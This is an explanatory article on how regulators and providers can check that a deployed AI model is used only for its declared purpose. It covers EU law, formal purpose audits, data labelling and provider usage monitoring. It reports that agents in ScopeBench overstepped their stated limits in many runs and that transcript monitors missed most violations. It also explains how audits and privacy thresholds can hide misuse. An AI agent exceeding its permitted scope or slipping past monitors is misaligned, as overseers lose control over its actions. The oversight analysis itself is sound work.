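# Technically verifying that a deployed AI system is used only for its declared purpose

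## What does it mean to verify that an AI system is used only for its declared purpose?

Organisations that deploy AI systems usually state what the systems are for, such as finding stolen cars, translating documents or sorting patients by urgency. This stated use is the system's declared purpose, and it may appear in a law, a contract or a public policy. Verifying the declaration means using evidence that does not rest on the organisation's word alone to check that the system serves only that purpose. Regulators want this kind of evidence, as do companies that sell AI models under restrictive terms, states that negotiate limits on AI with one another, and the people whose data the systems process.

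Suppose a software company builds a model that reads the notes and vital signs of people arriving at an emergency department and scores how urgently each of them needs care. The company is the provider, the organisation that makes the system and supplies it to others. A hospital uses the model and is the operator. (EU law calls it the "deployer", and gives "operator" a wider sense that includes providers.) Two years later, a health insurer obtains a copy of the model and runs it, unchanged, on the medical histories of people applying for cover. The insurer treats a high chance of needing urgent care as a reason to charge a high premium. It is now an operator too, for a use that the hospital's patients never heard of. The verifier is anyone who wants to find out whether this has happened, such as a regulator, the software company or a patients' group.

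The case is invented, but *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a similar one and cites UK Biobank, a medical research database that shared anonymised datasets with insurance providers.

### Purpose in European law

EU law contains two ideas of purpose, an older one for personal data and a newer one for AI products. The rule for personal data is called purpose limitation. Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. PANELFIT, a European guidance project on data protection, explains the rule as a limit on power, under which whoever gains power from holding data may use it only for the declared ends. A different use is still lawful if it is compatible with the original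 purpose, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier complain that the organisation holding the data makes that assessment itself. Scientific research, public-interest archiving and statistics count as compatible by default.

For AI products the key term is "intended purpose", which point 12 of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's instructions for use, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. A hospital's promise to its patients is not part of the definition. Providers therefore write the standard against which use is checked, and they have an interest in how it reads. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier worry that a provider could claim a harmless purpose to stay out of the Act's high-risk class, which carries heavier duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification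 of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, partly address this worry. Under them, a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its examples and marketing promote those uses. If the provider's documents present a system as good for almost anything, without consistent limits, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses. An official can check all this by reading the documents, but they don't show what a customer does with the product afterwards.

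*Annex III*, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes both uses in the hospital case. Point 5(d) covers emergency patient triage, and point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that the Commission's drafts expressly cite software that ranks patients in an emergency department. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place an insurer's claims management outside the high-risk category, because checking whether a claim is valid differs from deciding whom to insure and at what price. So if an underwriter and a claims handler used the same model's output for the same medical record, only the underwriter's use would be high-risk. Whether software could tell those two purposes apart is a separate, difficult question.

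Most of the duties that depend on a system's intended purpose do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main dates by a year or more.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, including "intended purpose", and the original list of prohibited practices |
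| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans covering AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements and duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | The same for high-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

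The duties of companies that make general-purpose models also apply already, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. In December 2026, the Act's high-risk rules, including the duty to keep logs, do not yet bind the hospital or the insurer. They bind the insurer from December 2027. The hospital may have until August 2028 if its system counts as a medical device, because the draft guidelines then apply Annex I first. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

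The GDPR does apply today, but a separate Omnibus proposal would amend its purpose rule, Article 5(1)(b), according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposals together would make it easier to present data reuse as AI development or scientific research.

### Binding the model as well as the data

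Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, argue that neither the rule for data nor the rule for products covers a trained model. In their example, a clinical research group records the voices of psychiatric patients, with consent, and trains a model that predicts depression or anxiety disorders from speech. While the group gathers recordings and trains on them, the GDPR limits it to its research purpose. If the group uses good anonymisation techniques in training, the resulting file of model weights contains no personal data, so purpose limitation no longer applies and the group may sell it. An insurer then runs the model on callers to its telephone hotline. That use involves personal data again, but about the callers rather than the patients. The GDPR covers it, but the insurer can comply by asking for consent, which people who need insurance are in no position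 to refuse.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would close the gap by prohibiting anyone from training, using or transferring a model for purposes other than those for which its training data was originally collected. Anyone who trains a model on existing data, anonymised or not, would also have to be able to prove what the data was first collected for. Beyond the patients' trust, they are concerned that a model trained on a few hundred volunteers can be used to make guesses about anybody whose voice someone can record. They therefore consider possession of the model dangerous even before anyone has applied it to a particular person.

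They attach several controls to the rule. A developer would trace the purpose of its training data and assess the model's possible secondary uses, including unintended ones. If the assessment found high-risk uses, the developer would register the model with a central authority, which would keep a public database. The authority would also decide whether the developer may publish the weights of such a model, and could instead require "hosted access", in which outsiders send queries to a model that stays on the developer's servers. For verification, hosted access is by far the most interesting of their proposals because it changes what an insurer is physically able to do, while tracing, assessment and registration produce documents.

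Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff say that reuse of this kind falls outside both laws. Their paper first appeared as a preprint in January 2024, before the AI Act had its final text, but they repeated the claim in a talk in June 2025. It seems slightly too strong. From December 2027, an insurer that scores health applicants with such a model will have the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and it may also take on a provider's obligations by giving the model a new purpose. But these are duties of care and documentation. An insurer that fulfils them may still use the model this way, and the sale of the model remains unrestricted.

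According to Grafenstein (2018), purpose limitation is "usually considered as a barrier to data-driven innovation", and much of the value of large datasets does come from findings that nobody planned. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that their rule applies to the finished model and its later uses, and that patients will share data more readily if they can trust where their data will end up. This is a good answer for a model that detects depression in speech.

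Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule, which requires every creator to state a purpose in advance, works much less well for general-purpose models. A large language model has no single purpose when its developer trains it, and its training text was written by many people for many different reasons. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* sets out a reading on which such systems are by definition built without any specific intended use, so most of the responsibility should move from the provider to the deployer. Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule, the provider of a general model could declare a purpose as broad as "help with text", which would cover the insurer's scoring. If the provider declared a narrow purpose instead, the rule would forbid most of what people do with these models.

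In the abstract of the published version, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe purpose limitation as "often impossible to enforce" for powerful models, and they offer this as a reason for reform. But a rule about models will have the same weakness unless somebody can check what the holder of a model does with it.

### Preventing, detecting, proving absence

Verifying that an AI system is used only for its declared purpose can mean preventing other uses, detecting them, or proving that none occurred. Suppose a hospital declares that it uses a model only for emergency admissions. Prevention makes other uses impossible or difficult. For example, the provider's servers might reject an insurer's account, or the model might fail on anything except an emergency admission form. Detection finds a forbidden use after it has begun, as when the provider notices an account submitting forty thousand medical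 histories in one night, which no emergency department would do. Proof shows an outsider that no forbidden use has taken place. A hospital that has kept to its declared purpose may want to prove this but be unable to.

Preventing misuse, detecting it, and proving that none occurred are separate tasks, and success at one does not ensure success at the others. A hospital can prevent all misuse of its model and still have no evidence to give a regulator beyond its own assurance. A provider can detect misuse every week without preventing any of it. Proving that no misuse occurred is the hardest of the three, largely because the party under suspicion holds the evidence.

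Verifying that an AI system is used only for its declared purpose is difficult because the claim covers every run of the system. A verifier can confirm that a hospital uses a model for triage by observing the emergency department for an hour. Confirming that the hospital uses it only for triage requires showing that nobody runs the model for anything else. A thousand authentic triage runs do not support that claim, because the verifier would be just as likely to see them if the hospital were secretly lending a copy of the model to an insurer.

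To support the negative claim, a verifier needs some assurance that it knows of every copy of the model, that the records cover every run of each copy, and that it can follow where the scores went. Suppose a complete log contains 100,000 runs, 100 of which served the insurer, and an auditor recognises a misuse on sight. If the auditor inspects a random 1% of the log, the chance of missing all 100 is about 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. With a 5% sample, it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Sampling therefore works well on a complete log, but if the insurer ran its own copy on its own computer, those 100 runs are not in the log, and the auditor will miss them at any sample size.

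Verifiers therefore tend to make narrower claims that they can support, for example that a certain machine ran a certain program between two dates. They also check measurable proxies for purpose, such as which model ran, who ran it, where and how often.

### Where the model runs

How much anyone can observe depends first on whose computer holds the model. The table shows the usual situation for five forms of deployment, though contracts can change it.

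| Form of deployment | What the provider can observe | What the operator can observe | What an outside verifier can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cloud: the operator sends requests to the provider's servers | Inputs, outputs, account, time and volume, unless it has agreed not to look | Its own requests, and what its staff do with the answers | Whatever the provider or operator discloses |
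| Customer's cloud: the model runs on servers that the operator rents | Often volume and billing, seldom content | Content, settings and logs | Little; the cloud company can see how hard the machines work |
| Isolated network: no connection to the internet | Nothing after delivery, unless the operator hands over records or admits staff | Everything | What an inspection on site turns up |
| Device: the model runs inside a camera, phone or scanner | What the device reports when it connects | Inputs, outputs and location, though often not the software itself | Where the device is, and how a purchased specimen behaves |
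| Downloadable weights: anyone may copy the model file | At most the download | Everything, with the power to alter and copy the model | Nothing, as a rule |

If the hospital only ever had access through the provider's cloud, the insurer has no file to obtain and must send its requests through somebody's account, where the provider may notice them. If the weights are downloadable, the insurer can get them without the hospital. EU legislators have begun to recognise this difference, at least for the new bans on intimate imagery. A recital of the European Union's Omnibus suggests that providers who keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could track and report misuse. It also makes corrective measures depend on how the provider released the system, and gives open-source release as an example.

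Even when the system runs in the provider's cloud, the provider can't see how its outputs are used after they leave. It can see that the model returned a score of 8 out of 10, but not whether a nurse or an underwriter read it. Hospitals also often have good reasons to choose arrangements that are harder to observe. For example, an isolated network prevents patient records from leaking, but it also prevents the verifier from seeing them.

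Attempts to give outsiders some information about how a system is used without showing them the records rely on a few technical tools. One is the hash, a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and if the procedure is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A regulator that has saved the hash of the approved triage model can therefore check whether the file on a hospital's server is that model, without keeping a copy of the model itself.

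A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. The signature does not prove that the message is true.

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that shields the code and data inside it even from the machine's owner. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement that typically includes a hash of the software it has loaded. A remote verifier can then learn which program the enclave is running.

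Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour, usually at a small fraction of the cost of building one. An insurer with the weights of the triage model could fine-tune it on past claims until it predicted expense instead of urgency. The altered file would have a different hash, but a regulator would discover this only if it knew the file existed and had access to it.

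## Can a machine tell what purpose a use serves?

If a nurse and an underwriter submit the same medical history to the same triage model, the processor does the same arithmetic and returns the same score. Inspecting the weights, input and output cannot distinguish the two uses, because they differ only in what each person does with the score.

Software therefore needs information from outside the computation to judge what purpose a use serves. Computer scientists have tried to infer the purpose from the sequence of actions around the use. They have also tried having someone label the purpose and having software enforce the label.

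### Purpose as part of a plan

The fullest attempt to infer purpose comes from Tschantz, Datta and Wing. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), they noted that existing tools for enforcing privacy rules all assumed someone had already marked each action with its purpose, but nobody had explained how to do the marking.

Their main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He takes an X-ray of a patient and sends the record to his own practice. US health privacy law lets him share the record for treatment, but he also earns money from the referral. An auditor can't tell whether the referral was for treatment by checking whether it helped the patient, because medical tests sometimes find nothing, and a physician who orders one in good faith is still treating the patient. Checking whether the referral was necessary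 doesn't work either. If either of two specialists could make the diagnosis, neither referral is necessary, but whichever one the physician picks is still for diagnosis.

Tschantz and colleagues conclude that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose as well as possible, and if the action is not redundant. For example, a physician who cared only about treatment would not send the X-ray on if it already showed the problem clearly.

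Tschantz, Datta and Wing tested this definition in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (2012) by surveying people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read a hospital policy under which staff share a patient's record with an outside specialist only to treat that patient. They then read four short stories in which a case worker shared a record, either to treat the patient or to cut the hospital's costs, and the treatment either succeeded or failed. The researchers received 207 replies and kept 187, excluding people who got two or more simple factual questions wrong.

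When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% of participants said the case worker had obeyed the policy and 4% said the opposite. When the case worker planned to save money but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had breached the policy and 24% said the opposite. Most participants therefore judged by the plan, not the outcome. The researchers concede that the stories stated the plan explicitly, which may have led participants to focus on it.

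Some of the 24% reasoned in their written comments that someone planning treatment would have shared the record anyway. An auditor who has only a log is in much the same position, since nobody tells the auditor the case worker's real goal.

### From plans to an algorithm

To make the definition checkable by a program, Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. It consists of:

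- a set of states, which are the situations a person can be in;
- a set of actions;
- for each state and action, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r(s, a), a number for how well action a in state s serves the purpose;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A strategy, which most textbooks call a policy, names one action for every state. The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of what follows, assuming that the person acts as well as possible from then on:

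Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and V(s) is the highest Q(s, a) of any action a in state s. A strategy is optimal if it picks an action with this value in every state. Each purpose has its own reward function, so "treatment" and "profit" can share the same states, actions and probabilities and differ only in r. The action "stop" is always worth zero, and any other action worth zero or less counts as redundant.

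The audit program solves the model for the permitted purpose and checks the log one step at a time. It reports a violation if it finds a step that is impossible under the model, an action worth less than the best one available, or a redundant action. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

### A stolen car and a former partner

Suppose a police force declares that it uses its number-plate cameras only to find stolen cars. An officer's former girlfriend drives her brother's car, and after they quarrel, her brother reports it stolen. The officer searches the camera records for the plate. He may want to find a stolen car or to know where she is.

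A toy model of this needs two states, "theft report open" and "theft report closed", and two actions, "search" and "stop". While the report is open, each search has a 50% chance of leading a patrol to the car, which closes the report permanently. The brother then lets her keep driving the car. Let γ be 0.9.

If the purpose is to find the car, recovering it has a reward of 10, so a search while the report is open has an expected reward of 5. The total value of searching, including later searches, satisfies V = 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V, so V is about 9.1. Stopping has a value of 0, so the officer should search. Once the report is closed, there is nothing left to find and searching has a value of 0.

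If the purpose is to follow the woman, suppose every search is worth 1, whether the report is open or closed. Searching forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10, which is again more than stopping is worth.

If the log contains only one search, made while the report was open, that search is optimal for both purposes, so even an auditor who knows every number in the model can't tell which purpose the officer had. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability" and find it in the physician's case too, where the referral that is best for a patient with an unclear X-ray also makes money.

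Suppose the report closes on Monday and the officer searches for the plate again on Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday. These searches don't help find a stolen car, but they carry no penalty, so they would pass a test of optimality alone. The rule against redundant actions excludes them. All of them are optimal for following the woman, so only that purpose fits the log. But an officer who wanted to locate her only once would have stopped after the first sighting, and his log would look like an honest colleague's.

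### What the comparison can establish

If a rule says the cameras are only for finding stolen cars, an audit of this kind can reveal a violation but can't confirm compliance, because the same actions might always suit some other purpose. Tschantz and colleagues consider proving compliance "practically impossible". If the rule instead says the cameras are not for following people, an audit can confirm compliance but can't prove a violation. The auditor can clear an officer whose searches would have been a poor way to follow anybody, but searches that suit following someone may also suit a permitted purpose. A declared purpose is an only-for rule, so its verifier can detect violations but can't confirm compliance, which would be more useful.

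Tschantz and colleagues are not much troubled by this, because someone whose log fits the permitted purpose is, at worst, doing the right things for the wrong reasons. That is reasonable for the physician, whose patient gets a suitable test either way, but less reassuring for the officer, who now knows where his former partner was and can act on that knowledge without any log recording it.

A rule can also forbid using certain information for a particular purpose. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing consider an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing, but whose database includes gender in every record it returns. The network can show one of three advertisements. The first scores 9 with women and 3 with men, the second scores 7 with everyone, and the third scores 3 with women and 9 with men. A network that ignores gender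 should expect an average of 6 from the first or third and 7 from the second, so it should always show the second. If the log shows women getting the first advertisement and men the third, the network has broken its promise. An auditor can discover this without seeing the network's code, which makes the method attractive for AI systems whose internal workings are hard to understand.

The network can use gender and still pass the audit if the second advertisement comes in two equally good versions. It can show one version to women and the other to men. Every choice is then optimal for someone who ignores gender, but anyone who sees which version appeared can tell the visitor's gender. Tschantz and colleagues suggest comparing how the network treats many visitors, which can expose the pattern.

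### What the auditor has to know

The method assumes that the auditor knows which goals people might have, that people pursue their goals nearly optimally, and that the auditor's model of their situation is complete.

If the auditor's model omits a legitimate goal, such as looking for a missing person, the program will report an honest search as a violation. Adding the goal solves this but also gives a dishonest officer another excuse. Tschantz and colleagues think that in health care the list of possible purposes (treatment, billing, research, training) may be short enough to test one by one. Elsewhere the list is open-ended, though an auditor with legal powers could make people state their purpose and then check whether that purpose fits the log.

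The theory also gives odd results when people pursue several goals at once. Tschantz and colleagues describe a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and a lecture to give in Washington. He would rather drive to either city, but he only has time for both if he flies. Since he would not fly for either event alone, the theory implies that his flight to New York is partly for the lecture in Washington, although no conference would reimburse him for it on that basis. Tschantz and colleagues leave this problem open. It would matter for a hospital that used triage scores both to treat patients and to control costs.

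When behaviour is not near-optimal, both false accusations and missed violations are possible. Under an only-for rule, an honest but clumsy officer looks guilty because his searches were not the best way to find the car. Under a not-for rule, a stalker may look innocent if his searches were a clumsy way to follow someone.

The assumption of a complete model is probably the hardest to meet. If nobody told the officer that the theft report had been closed, for example, his later searches made sense given what he believed, and the auditor's model is wrong about what he knew. Tschantz and colleagues point out that an adverse result may mean that the person had another purpose, used forbidden information, understood the situation differently or planned badly. Only the first two are misuse. The program also assumes that the log records every relevant step. If entries are missing, the auditor must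 consider every course of action that could have left the same log.

Complete models also grow very quickly. Tschantz and colleagues modelled a physician who decides whether to read patients' records in a regional database before seeing the patients. With two patients and a memory of two steps, the model had 64 states, and one audit took between 1.3 and 27 seconds on a small laptop. With three patients and three steps, it had 625 states, and one audit took between 4 and 70 minutes. By their formula, ten patients and ten steps would need about 743 billion states. Their code was not optimised and computers are faster now, but this does little to offset such rapid growth. They recommend the method partly for writing rules in advance, since a hospital can run it on imagined cases and turn the results into a plain instruction for staff.

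### Labels in place of plans

Older methods use labels instead of modelling anyone's plans. Someone decides beforehand what each record, job or piece of code is for and labels it, and software enforces the label.

In purpose-based access control, which Ji-Won Byun and colleagues developed in the 2000s, an administrator attaches purposes to records and to job roles, and the database opens a record only to someone whose role has a matching purpose. A hospital could label its triage records "emergency care" and give that purpose to emergency nurses, so an insurance clerk couldn't open them. But a nurse could still open a neighbour's record out of curiosity. Tschantz and colleagues observe that the method provides no basis for deciding which purposes belong to which role, and can't stop people from using their role for something else. They also discuss an alternative by Agrawal and colleagues,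 in which users state a purpose with each request and software flags requests that look unlike earlier ones with the same stated purpose. This provides some check on the stated purpose, but it misses snooping that looks like ordinary use.

One-word labels are also vague. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, note that a company that collects email addresses for "communication" could take this to cover both billing and marketing. They instead define a purpose as a workflow, a set of tasks with rules about their order, and write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about before and after. In their example, a recruitment company may fetch a student's exam results only after the student has agreed, and the employee who interviews the student must not be the one who searches for jobs. Software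 monitors each step and permits it only if the workflow can still finish. This is much stricter than a role label, because a snoop would have to go through the whole procedure. However, they take the policies as given, and an employee who follows every step can still copy the exam results for some other use.

Information-flow tracking attaches the label to the data and keeps it there as the data is processed. *Enforcing the GDPR*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, describes a system that gives every piece of personal data an identifier when it enters a web application. A special programming language carries the identifiers through each calculation, so a result that depends on Alice's data keeps her identifier. The application must declare a purpose for each output. If Alice has not consented to that purpose, and the application has claimed no other legal ground, the system blocks the output. In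 tests on three small applications, ordinary requests took less than 75 milliseconds, at most about ten times as long as without the protection.

The system's weak point is that it relies on developers to label the purpose of each use correctly. In the tests, developers had written the labels "service", "analytics" and "marketing" into the applications' code. If a developer labels an advertisement "service", the system allows it as long as Alice agreed to "service". An application can also claim a legal ground, which the system records without checking, because Hublet and colleagues hold that software cannot make that check.

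Meta runs a system of this type on a far larger scale. Meta (2024) explains that it first combined permission checks at individual points with data lineage, a map of where data travels, but staff still had to audit many separate datasets and systems. It then built Policy Zones, which control who may access data and how software processes and transfers it in real time. Meta (2025) describes how Policy Zones work in batch processing systems, which process large stores of data in bulk. Waye (2025), in *Policy Zones*, says the system provides "strong guarantees" about the purposes for which Meta processes data.

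Software can plausibly enforce purpose limits on the flow of data. If a phone number carries a label that allows only security uses, tracking can keep it out of advertising code even after it passes through several intermediate datasets. But the guarantee holds only if someone labelled the phone number correctly and the code that reads it really serves security. People inside Meta decide both, and outsiders have to take Meta's word for the result. Attestation from a secure enclave could show an outsider that this software was running, but the outsider would still have to trust whoever wrote the labels.

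Machine learning makes tracking harder because almost every training example slightly changes almost every weight in a neural network. Under strict tracking, each output of a trained model would therefore carry the identifiers of everyone in the training data, and one person's refusal would block every output. If engineers remove the identifiers at training, the system no longer covers the model, much as the GDPR does not cover Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's voice model.

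Labels are still worth having. In a company with thousands of engineers, much misuse probably comes from people who don't know where a dataset came from, and labels prevent that. Someone who misuses data on purpose has to record something false, which an investigator can later use as evidence against them. Police officers create this kind of label when they enter a reason for a search in a license-plate log.

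### Measurable stand-ins for purpose

Because people can deny their motives, Tschantz and colleagues conclude that organisations have good reason to ban conflicts of interest and divide duties between people, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient. A hospital might forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. It would lose some referrals that were good for the patient, but its auditors would only need to find out who owns the practice, not why the physician made the referral. A police force could similarly require a second officer to approve any search for a licence plate whose theft report is closed.

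Ownership of the practice is a proxy for purpose, and proxies are stronger evidence when combined. If a triage model runs only inside the emergency department, only on admission forms, and about as often as patients arrive, an insurer has little opportunity to use it. This helps only if the verifier can trust the measurements, because an operator that controls all the records can falsify them together.

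| Proxy | What it can show about purpose | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran | That the approved program ran, and not one retrained for another task | The same model can serve permitted and forbidden ends; hidden copies leave no trace |
| User, account or role | That someone with a suitable job made the request | People with suitable jobs have private motives, and they share accounts |
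| Link between the user and the person concerned | Whether the user had a private reason to look | Many links are unknown to the auditor; strict rules also block honest work |
| Place or network | That the request came from the emergency department and not from an insurer's office | Remote access can disguise the origin, and the answer can travel anywhere |
| Volume and timing | Whether use matches the demand that the declared purpose would create | Small-scale misuse disappears in normal traffic; one plate search is enough to find someone |
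| Content of the inputs | Whether requests look like the declared task | A nurse and an underwriter can submit the same record |
| Stated reason or label | What someone was willing to put on record | The software trusts whoever wrote it, and a vague label covers almost anything |
| Sequence of actions | That behaviour does not fit the permitted purpose | It can't confirm compliance; it needs a full log and a good model, and honest mistakes resemble misuse |
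| What happens to the output | Whether a score changed a place in the queue or the price of a policy | This usually happens outside the system, in another organisation's files or in someone's head |

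## What can a provider learn by monitoring use?

A provider that hosts a model on its own servers can measure several proxies for purpose at once. Usage monitoring means watching these proxies for signs of a use the provider does not permit. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both monitor their users and publish some of their findings.

### From one request to a banned account

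Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to break a rule. In March 2025, Anthropic described classifiers that check users' requests and check Claude's replies either before or after delivery. A check before delivery can block the reply, while a later check can only raise an alert. The classifier needs the text only during scoring, and no person has to read it. But an investigator can learn little from a score alone, so providers commonly also keep the text for a while, unless the customer's contract forbids it.

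Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so providers also look for patterns in accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and traffic routed through home internet connections. To find such a pool, a provider has to keep sign-up details, payment data, network addresses and times of use. Software can search these records, and security staff see the results.

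Identity checks can also tell a provider who the user is. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when its systems detect signs that an account is reselling access or operating from a country the company does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. The provider, or a firm it hires, then holds identity records as well.

Verifying a customer's identity doesn't show who is sending the requests. In several of Anthropic's cases, thieves stole API keys, the passwords a customer's software uses to call the model, and their requests appeared under the owner's name. Knowing who the user is also doesn't establish the purpose. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russia-based team writing software for attack drones, and eight of them did only ordinary freelance work. In the hospital case, an identity check would stop an insurer from posing as a hospital, but it wouldn't stop a hospital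 employee from running applicants' records for the insurer.

Human investigators handle the last stage of monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, cases reach them from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The investigators review the activity, identify who is behind it where they can, and ban the accounts. They can learn a lot about users this way. For example, Anthropic's 2026 report identifies two members of one hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and adds that one was interviewing for a job at a named security company.

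### Summaries of many conversations

No staff could read millions of conversations, and few customers would want them to. In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's researchers presented a system that summarises use in bulk while trying to protect individual users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, sets out how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description, for example of what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details.
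2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards clusters with too few conversations or users. Fewer than 50 conversations is one possible cut-off.
3. A model summarises each remaining cluster.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy, from 1 (it contains names or locations) to 5 (it contains only general details).

A further step sorts the clusters into a hierarchy for browsing. The people using the system see the summaries, while the conversations stay in the provider's storage.

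Researchers have since applied Clio to more than four million Claude conversations to learn which economic tasks people use chatbots for. Anthropic has also used Clio and hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, to investigate misuse.

Clio has an advantage over a classifier for checking a declared purpose because nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. If a provider ran it on the hospital's account alone, a cluster about pricing insurance applicants would stand out among the clusters about emergency patients. But the minimum cluster size that protects privacy also hides small-scale misuse. With a minimum of 50, an employee who looked up 49 applicants might not produce a cluster.

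Clio's privacy protections usually work but come with no mathematical guarantee. Its developers acknowledge that identifying details could get past several protections if they fail in related ways, and that a summary could expose a community without naming anyone in it.

*Urania* (2025) attempts to replace these heuristics with differential privacy, a formal limit on how much one person's data can affect what is published. In its simplest form, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number fixed in advance. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. This gives patients a much better guarantee than the heuristics do. But because the output looks nearly the same whether or not any one person took part, the system also hides a lone misuser if the person it protects is the user. A provider could instead protect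 each patient, in which case an insurer's 40,000 applicants would still show up as a group.

### Banned uses and permitted uses

Most monitoring enforces a list of banned uses, such as fraud, weapons development or covert surveillance, whereas a declared purpose usually permits a single use and rules out the rest. A filter for weapons and fraud would not stop the hospital from using its system to price health insurance, because that is a lawful business. To hold the hospital to emergency triage, a monitor would have to recognise every other use, and nobody can collect examples of them all.

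General-purpose chatbots are poor at keeping to an assigned role without extra prompting. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models refuse requests outside such a role, and even the strongest were far from reliable. Adding reminders to the prompt substantially improved refusals.

Purpose-built filters do better, but they reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) and *Agentic Clustering* (2026) both report tests on CLINC150, a standard collection of requests on topics such as banking and travel, mixed with requests that fit none of the categories. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) covers models that accept or reject each request. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) covers small models trained only to take pizza and drinks orders.

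| System | Out-of-scope requests it missed | In-scope requests it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, an older language model trained for the task (*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*) | 41.9% | not comparable |
| Claude (same test) | 14.4% | not comparable |
| Classifier in *Agentic Clustering* | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| Hosted gate model (*Benchmarking System One decision models*) | 31% | 8% |
| Nimble-9B, a stricter gate | 3% | 34% |
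| Kev-9B, stricter still | 1.5% | 39% |
| Ordering models built on Qwen (*Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*) | 1.0–4.1% | 2.1–5.4% |
| Ordering models built on LFM2 | 1.7–2.8% | 6.3–10.1% |

The ordering models perform best, probably because their task is so narrow, but many of their mistakes involved polite or conversational phrases. They were trained on artificial orders that contained no greetings or thanks, and nearly every real order they refused contained a word missing from that training data. In one, the customer had explained that friends were coming over. A triage filter that wrongly refused unusually phrased requests could delay care, so a hospital would probably insist on a lenient setting, which lets more misuse through.

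Some of the errors also came from vague boundaries. In *Agentic Clustering*, the classifier sometimes applied a category's description correctly, but the description itself was wrong. A declared purpose in a contract can have the same fault.

Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are harder to hold to a scope. In *ScopeBench* (2026), agents built on eight models stayed within the stated limits in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. A second model judged the runs and detected only 9.3% to 49.2% of the violations that a mechanical check had confirmed, depending on the agent. A monitor that reads transcripts for signs of trouble can therefore miss most of what a simple check of the agent's actions would catch.

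All of these tests also use requests that differ visibly from the permitted ones, whereas an underwriter's request can be identical to a nurse's.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts when violations are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 breaks a rule, for a total of 100 violations. A classifier that detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would raise 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. If each alert took five minutes to review, the provider would need about 105 full-time reviewers.

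Detecting more of the misuse would hardly help, since detecting all of it would add only five true alerts. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

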